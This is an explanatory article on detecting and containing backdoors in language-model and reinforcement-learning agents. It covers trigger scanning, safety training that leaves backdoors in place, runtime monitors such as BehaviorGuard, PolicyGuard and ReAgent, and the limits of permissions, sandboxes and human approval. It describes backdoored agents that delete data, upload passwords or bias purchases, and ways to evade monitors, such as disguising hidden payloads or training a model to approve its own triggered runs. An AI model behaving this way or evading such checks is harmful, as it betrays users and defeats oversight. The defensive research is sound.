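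One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. In standard deviations, triggered prompts scored about 204 above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7 above. Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of prompts by score for each suspect model and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The rankings for eight backdoored models got between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The model with the lowest result had a fixed trigger word, the kind of backdoor on which Microsoft's scanner does best.

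The two methods also differ on triggers defined by meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poisoned examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. This casts doubt on whether Microsoft's scanner, which relies on that memorisation, would find this kind of backdoor, although they did not test the complete scanner.

The reported results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers had a language model write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A tester whose collection lacked such prompts would have less to find. The method also returns only a list of suspicious prompts. A person must then work out what the model does in response, which could be difficult if the target behaviour takes nine steps in a simulated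 kitchen.

Any comparison also depends on a reference model without the backdoor. If the suspect and the reference inherited the same backdoor, they will respond to the trigger in the same way and the score will stay low, according to a comment on *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to…*, a LessWrong post about this approach. Adding more reference models doesn't help if they all have the same ancestor.

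### Training a backdoor out

Giving a downloaded model further safety training may not remove a backdoor, so it is not a reliable substitute for detection. The best-known negative result is *Sleeper Agents*, which also supplied the two test tasks for Microsoft's scanner. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

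A likely explanation is that those prompts resembled the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor, so training the model to behave well on them taught it to respond only to the real trigger. The agents in *BadAgent* and *Malice in Agentland* also kept their backdoors after further training on clean data.

A backdoor is much easier to remove if the defender knows the trigger and can retrain the model on it, as Jiao and colleagues did with BALD. A scanner that recovers a working trigger would allow the same retraining for an unknown backdoor, but a buyer who found a backdoor would have good reason to discard the model, since it might contain another.

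Newer proposals try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender uses a harmless backdoor, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms, so removing one can also disable the other. *Lethe* tries to dilute what the attacker taught the model, and other researchers delete the neurons that seem most responsible for the backdoor.

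*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed it. A defender who deletes whatever responds most strongly to a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers expect the features that detect a trigger to differ from those that control the behaviour in other backdoors too, but they knew the trigger and chose a harmless behaviour that was easy to recognise.

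Knowing the trigger also allowed the researchers to check whether the backdoor had stopped working. A defender who has treated a model for an unknown backdoor can't check this. The model will pass the same ordinary tests whether the treatment removed the backdoor, only made it more selective, or had nothing to remove.

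## Can a corrupted decision be caught while the agent runs?

A model can pass every scan and still contain a backdoor, so a developer may also want to monitor the agent while it runs. The developer doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the monitor is only needed once the trigger has appeared. The monitor must detect the change in the agent's behavior before the harmful action takes effect, without interrupting ordinary work.

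False alarms accumulate over a run. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary steps, and the steps are independent, the share of 100-step runs with at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

To raise a false alarm in only 1 per cent of runs of about 100 steps, the detector could flag no more than about one ordinary step in 10,000. This estimate assumes that false alarms occur independently. Because neighbouring steps tend to be alike, false alarms usually come in clusters, so the estimate somewhat overstates the problem.

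A monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before it acts, which filters out most isolated false alarms but delays its response. Some agents leave enough time for this. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) observed that backdoored agents typically needed at least 7 malicious steps in a row to lose an Atari game, and at least 10 to lose a contest between simulated bodies. The same delay would be too long for a coding agent, which can upload a password in a single step.

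### Removing the trigger from the input

A defender could also try to keep the trigger from reaching the agent. Bharti and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2022, with a mathematical guarantee. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describes and tests it.

The defender collects observations from an environment without triggers and works out the directions in which they vary. Together these directions form a "safe subspace". Before the agent receives an observation $s$, a projection $P$ removes everything outside that subspace. If the trigger $\delta$ lies entirely outside it, then

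$$P(s+\delta)=Ps+P\delta=Ps$$

The agent receives the same input with or without the trigger, so it can't respond to the trigger. The defender doesn't need to retrain the agent or know what the trigger looks like.

The guarantee covers only triggers that lie outside the safe subspace, and the defender also needs enough clean observations to estimate that subspace well. A white square in the corner of a Breakout screen lies outside the subspace because ordinary play never puts anything there. Vyas and colleagues instead used a single missing tile in the wall that the player knocks down as the trigger. Tiles regularly go missing during play, although the rules make this particular gap practically impossible. The defence neutralised the white square but left the gap in place, and the agent's score did not recover. Changing the number of dimensions in the subspace made little difference.

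The defence can also damage ordinary play. *BehaviorGuard* compares it with several other methods and reports that it cut the average Breakout score from 445 to 212 when no trigger was present. That test built the subspace from only ten episodes, which may be part of the reason. Vyas and colleagues found that the procedure is also slow, taking several days, which was longer than training the agent took.

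### Unusual activity inside the network

Vyas and colleagues then looked for signs of the trigger inside the agent's network. Their agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a river of lava. The trigger is a group of extra lava squares that forms a cross with the river, and it makes the agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and an ordinary one both succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

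The detector needs the network's weights and a record of normal activity, in this case 10,000 episodes without triggers. For each neuron $i$ it stores a low and a high limit, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the neuron's normal activation. It then counts the neurons outside their limits:

$$C(s)=\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[h_i(s)<q_i^{\text{low}}\ \text{or}\ h_i(s)>q_i^{\text{high}}\big]$$

With these limits, each neuron is outside its range about 4 per cent of the time in ordinary episodes. The detector raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. The best version caught 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others.

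That version was the best of 720 combinations of limits and thresholds. A defender who has never seen the trigger could choose a setting with few false alarms but couldn't check which one catches the most attacks. The rates also apply to whole episodes, so they don't show whether the alarm comes before the agent steps into the lava. After an alarm, the system would need a fallback, and Vyas and colleagues suggest handing a car over to a human operator. With a false alarm on 3 per cent of journeys, a fleet making 1,000 journeys a day would hand over control needlessly about 30 times a day.

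### Unusual probabilities of action

BehaviorGuard, published in May 2026, uses the probabilities that a policy gives to its possible actions. During clean runs, it records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At each later step $t$ it calculates a drift score:

$$D_t=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2$$

Suppose an action normally has a probability of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy now gives it 0.50. That is four standard deviations above the mean, so this action adds 8 to the score. The averages don't depend on the state, so a rare but legitimate situation can also produce a high score.

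The researchers set the alarm level at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about one clean step in 20 exceeds it. The guard therefore acts only after five high scores in a row. Then, as long as the scores stay high, it has a 50% chance of replacing each of the agent's actions with the most common action at the same point in the clean runs.

The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the contests, over 1,000 rounds each.

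| Game | No trigger, no guard | Trigger, no guard | Trigger, with guard | No trigger, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 465 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 775 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | 1,673 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 51.0% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 33.3% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 49.4% |

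BehaviorGuard restored almost all of the lost performance and did no visible harm to ordinary play. It also worked against an attack that keeps its rewards within the normal range, as Q-Incept does. It scored 1.09 on that attack, on a scale where 1 means full recovery. SHINE, an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, scored 0.72. BehaviorGuard made the agent about 18 per cent slower.

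In Breakout, the agent did better with the trigger and the guard than it ever did on its own. The guard's replacement actions must sometimes have been better than the agent's choices, which is plausible in a game that plays out much the same way each time. In traffic, the most common action at the 300th step of earlier journeys would be a poor guide to what a car should do now.

A backdoor spreads the scores out in the Atari games, but in contests between agents, BACKDOORL's victims had unusually uniform scores. The researchers therefore added a measure of how quickly the distribution of scores changes from step to step. This raised the share of triggered contests that the detector caught from 45–52 per cent to 88–92 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

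*BehaviorGuard* notes that the clean baseline may need recalibrating when the policy or its opponents change, and that the experiments did not include an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small. Because the method waits for five high scores, it also cannot stop a backdoor that does its damage in a single action.

### Unfamiliar combinations of state and action

PolicyGuard, which followed in June 2026, measures how unfamiliar each combination of state and action is as the agent runs. It doesn't need the agent's weights or action probabilities.

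The defender first records 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. A recurrent network turns the history up to each step into a list of numbers, $h$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a degree of uncertainty to each of its predictions, then learns to predict the final reward. PolicyGuard ignores the prediction and uses the uncertainty, which grows as $h$ moves away from anything in the clean episodes. With a single reference point $z$, and leaving out a term for the model's uncertainty about that point, the score would be

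$$U=1-k(h,z)^2,\qquad k(h,z)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert h-z\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

The score is 0 at the reference point, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at twice that distance. The real model uses many reference points.

The calculation needs a complete episode, but a monitor has to judge each step before the later ones happen. Guo and Huang therefore join the agent's history so far to the remaining steps of many recorded clean episodes, calculate the uncertainty for each combination, and average the middle half of the results.

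Detection is measured by the probability that a malicious step scores higher than a normal one when both are chosen at random, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.856 when the triggers were patches on the screen in three Atari games, and 0.859 when they were an opponent's movements in four contests. An older detector, STRIP, reached 0.900 on the patches, but it needs the agent's action probabilities.

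PolicyGuard's main advantage was on hard-coded backdoors, in which an ordinary "if" statement switches the agent to a separate losing policy. PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878 on these, while STRIP and three other detectors did no better than chance. SHINE scored 0.826 and 0.810, but it works only after the episode ends.

Against Q-Incept in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3 per cent of malicious steps and wrongly flagged 10.1 per cent of normal ones. If every flag raised an alarm, almost every 200-step episode would contain a false one. The monitor could instead raise an alarm only when it flags at least three steps in a block of four. If errors are independent, it would still catch about 74 per cent of attacks within the first four malicious steps. About 17 per cent of ordinary 200-step episodes would then contain a false alarm, which is far fewer but still too many for most uses.

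Guo and Huang also tried to evade their own detector. They chose malicious actions close to the agent's normal ones, so that the uncertainty stayed at its usual level. At the usual poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the agent did not learn the backdoor. Above 40 per cent it did, but its normal performance fell and the uncertainty rose again. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors that make an agent lose, since losing quickly requires unusual play. It is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a backdoor whose target behaviour is an ordinary action at a slightly wrong moment.

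The accompanying proof doesn't settle that question. It shows that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty only by assuming that they lie farther from the reference points than normal steps do, which is most of what a defender would want to know. PolicyGuard also takes no action after an alarm, so Guo and Huang suggest combining it with a safe default action. They tested PolicyGuard only in simulation.

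### Two signals that fail on language-model agents

A language-model agent has far more possible outputs than a player of Breakout, and detectors that look for unusual ones have done badly.

Yang and colleagues tested a detector called DAN on their sneaker-buying agents. DAN, which was designed for text classifiers, measures how far a model's internal state lies from the states that clean examples produce, and rejects anything too distant. At a setting that rejected 5 per cent of clean examples, DAN accepted between 83 and 100 per cent of the poisoned ones. The 83 per cent figure comes from tests in which the researchers gave DAN the number of the round where the trigger appeared, which no real defender would know. When the trigger was in the search results, DAN accepted every poisoned example even with that help. Yang and colleagues say the attack is hard to detect because it shows up as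 one short phrase in a long thought. They expect attacks on the translation agent to be even harder to detect, because its answers don't change at all.

*BackdoorAgent* found that the probabilities of an agent's words barely differ between clean and attacked runs. Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute this to averaging over the whole run, which hides a malicious effect spread across many steps of ordinary reasoning.

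### Comparing the request, the thoughts and the actions

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReAgent, a method that looks for contradictions instead of unusual text. ReAgent uses the suspect agent's own model to make two checks.

At each step, the model judges whether the action fits the thought that precedes it. If the thought is about listing a directory and the command deletes files, the action fails the check. When the task is complete, the model reconstructs the user's request from the list of thoughts alone and compares the result with the actual request.

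An attacker who corrupts only the agent's action risks detection because the action no longer matches the thought. Corrupting the thought as well removes that mismatch but makes the malicious aim part of the plan, so the aim tends to appear in the reconstructed request.

Li and colleagues poisoned half of the training data for three kinds of agent. The backdoors made one agent delete text files, another delete rows from a database table it was supposed to update, and a third buy a particular brand of sneakers. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that ReAgent missed, followed by the percentage of harmless runs it flagged.

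| Task | What the backdoor corrupts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Actions | 44 / 5 | 47 / 6 | 24 / 3 |
| Operating system | Thoughts and actions | 24 / 5 | 30 / 4 | 28 / 4 |
| Database | Actions | 2 / 10 | 14 / 5 | 33 / 8 |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4 / 8 | 6 / 7 | 10 / 6 |
| Shopping | Actions | 10 / 12 | 21 / 17 | 48 / 22 |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12 / 17 | 16 / 24 | 37 / 16 |

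The three older defences in the same comparison let through between 46 and 99 per cent of attacks. All the models in the table are now old. GPT-4o, the newest tested, missed 12 per cent of attacks on the operating-system task and flagged 6 per cent of harmless runs.

Many false alarms came from harmless differences in wording. In one case, the user asked for a price below 40 dollars, the reconstruction had "within my price range", and the model judged that the two did not match. In one comparison, asking the model to explain each verdict cut false alarms from 38 to 6 per cent and missed attacks from 14 to 10 per cent.

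The table overstates how well ReAgent would work in practice against backdoors that corrupt thoughts and actions together. The step-by-step check is weak against them because the thought and the action agree, so most of the detection comes from the reconstructed request. But ReAgent reconstructs the request only after the agent has finished. By then the database rows are gone, and the owner who receives the alarm has to restore a backup. Li and colleagues count this as a stopped attack. A developer could run the reconstruction before every risky action, but Li and colleagues did not test this, and an unfinished plan would probably produce more mismatches.

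ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to check itself. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored agent can still analyse and explain, which is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know about ReAgent. An attacker who does know about it could add training examples in which the model approves its own triggered runs. A separate, trusted model would be a safer judge, but it would add the kind of delay that Xie and Wei-Kocsis measured in their robot car.

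The method is weakest when the malicious choice fits the request. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the shopping agent, since buying a particular brand of sneakers still satisfies a request for sneakers. ReAgent caught many of these attacks because the brand's name appeared in the reconstructed request. But a request reconstructed from the translation agent's thoughts would ask for a translation, which is what the user wanted.

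### An early warning in a system of several agents

Fernandez Arias and colleagues measured how early an alarm can come in their rebuilt version of the *Collaborative Shadows* attack, which hides encrypted pieces of a program in tool results. The program runs only after the job ends, so an alarm at any point during the job is early enough.

Their detector calculates simple statistics about everything the agents have written and received so far, such as how random the text looks. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these into a probability that the run is under attack. The researchers trained it on partial runs because it has to judge runs still in progress. It flagged 99.5 per cent of the 428 successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps still to go in runs that averaged 14 steps. It almost never raised a false alarm before the first piece arrived.

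The detector's false-alarm rate was 1.1 per cent on the 1,101 runs that contained no piece of the program. The rate was 27.6 per cent over all safe runs, because the study also counts a run as safe if the pieces were present but the program never ran. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 80 per cent of such failed attacks, which most operators would want to know about.

The detector may be responding to the fact that encrypted text looks random or that it makes a tool's reply longer than usual. To remove the random appearance, the researchers rewrote the logs so that ordinary English words encoded the same pieces. They also compared a detector that uses the whole run so far with one that uses only the latest tool result. The table gives the share of successful attacks each detector caught, with thresholds set for about 1 per cent false alarms on runs without any pieces.

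| Hidden pieces | Detector uses | Length available | Length withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted text | Whole run so far | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Encrypted text | Latest result only | 100% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary words | Whole run so far | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Ordinary words | Latest result only | 77.8% | 30.4% |

One tool result is enough to detect encrypted text, so the early warning's success depends little on combining evidence from several agents. Earlier steps help only when both clues are gone, and then the detector misses more than half of the attacks. The disguised version exists only as edited logs, and agents might behave differently if someone ran them on it.

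The detector also depends on the tools it was trained with. After training on runs with weather, news and geography tools, it caught essentially none of the attacks on a staff database. It still tended to rate attacked runs as more suspicious than safe ones, but ordinary database output differs so much from the output of the training tools that the alarm threshold was wrong. A developer who adds new tools would need to recalibrate the detector.

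General-purpose monitors did not help. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, flagged 91.8 per cent of all runs, while a small Qwen model prompted for a verdict caught about 1 per cent of the attacks. The agents' reasoning is normal at every step in these attacks, so there is no bad behaviour for a monitor to detect. Each monitor works on the kind of evidence that a particular attack leaves; SilentCall's credential upload, for example, is visible to a monitor that checks tool calls.

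### Limits that don't need an alarm

A developer can also limit what a corrupted decision can do, whether or not anyone detects it. These limits have to be in the harness or the machine's controls, where the model can't change them.

Narrow permissions limit the harm a backdoored agent can do. An agent that can't read the file with the user's passwords can't upload them, and an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete its rows. Permissions can also restrict a coding agent to the few servers its task requires. For a robot arm, the equivalent is a cap on speed and force, or an area the arm can't enter. But permissions can't block the actions a task requires. An agent whose job is to delete old records needs permission to delete records, and a backdoor can make it delete the wrong ones.

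Running an agent in a sandbox limits the damage it can do. If the sandbox holds a temporary copy of a project, the agent can destroy only that copy. In the OpenClaw tests, a sandbox was far more effective than written warnings. But a sandbox with an open network connection doesn't stop the agent from leaking data. A sandbox also stops protecting the original project once someone accepts the agent's work, because any flaw hidden in the finished code enters the project too.

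Human approval can stop a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. It suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The harness should show the person the exact command and its destination, because the agent's description may leave out the harmful part. It should also request approval for each command separately, because a person could miss an upload like SilentCall's beside a legitimate command. Approval stops being useful if requests come too often, or if the user has turned on automatic approval before the trigger appears. It is also too slow for a car that has to choose a lane within a second.

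A biased choice can pass all of these limits. The sneaker-buying agent has permission to shop, stays within the customer's budget and damages nothing. If the shop asks the customer to confirm the order, the customer sees a reasonable pair of shoes in the right size and agrees. The translation agent calls a tool that its developer has approved. The most reliable protection is to take the choice away from the agent, for instance by having an ordinary program rank the products or by fixing one trusted translation tool in advance. This works only where someone can write a good rule for choosing, and people often use agents for choices that they can't reduce to a rule.
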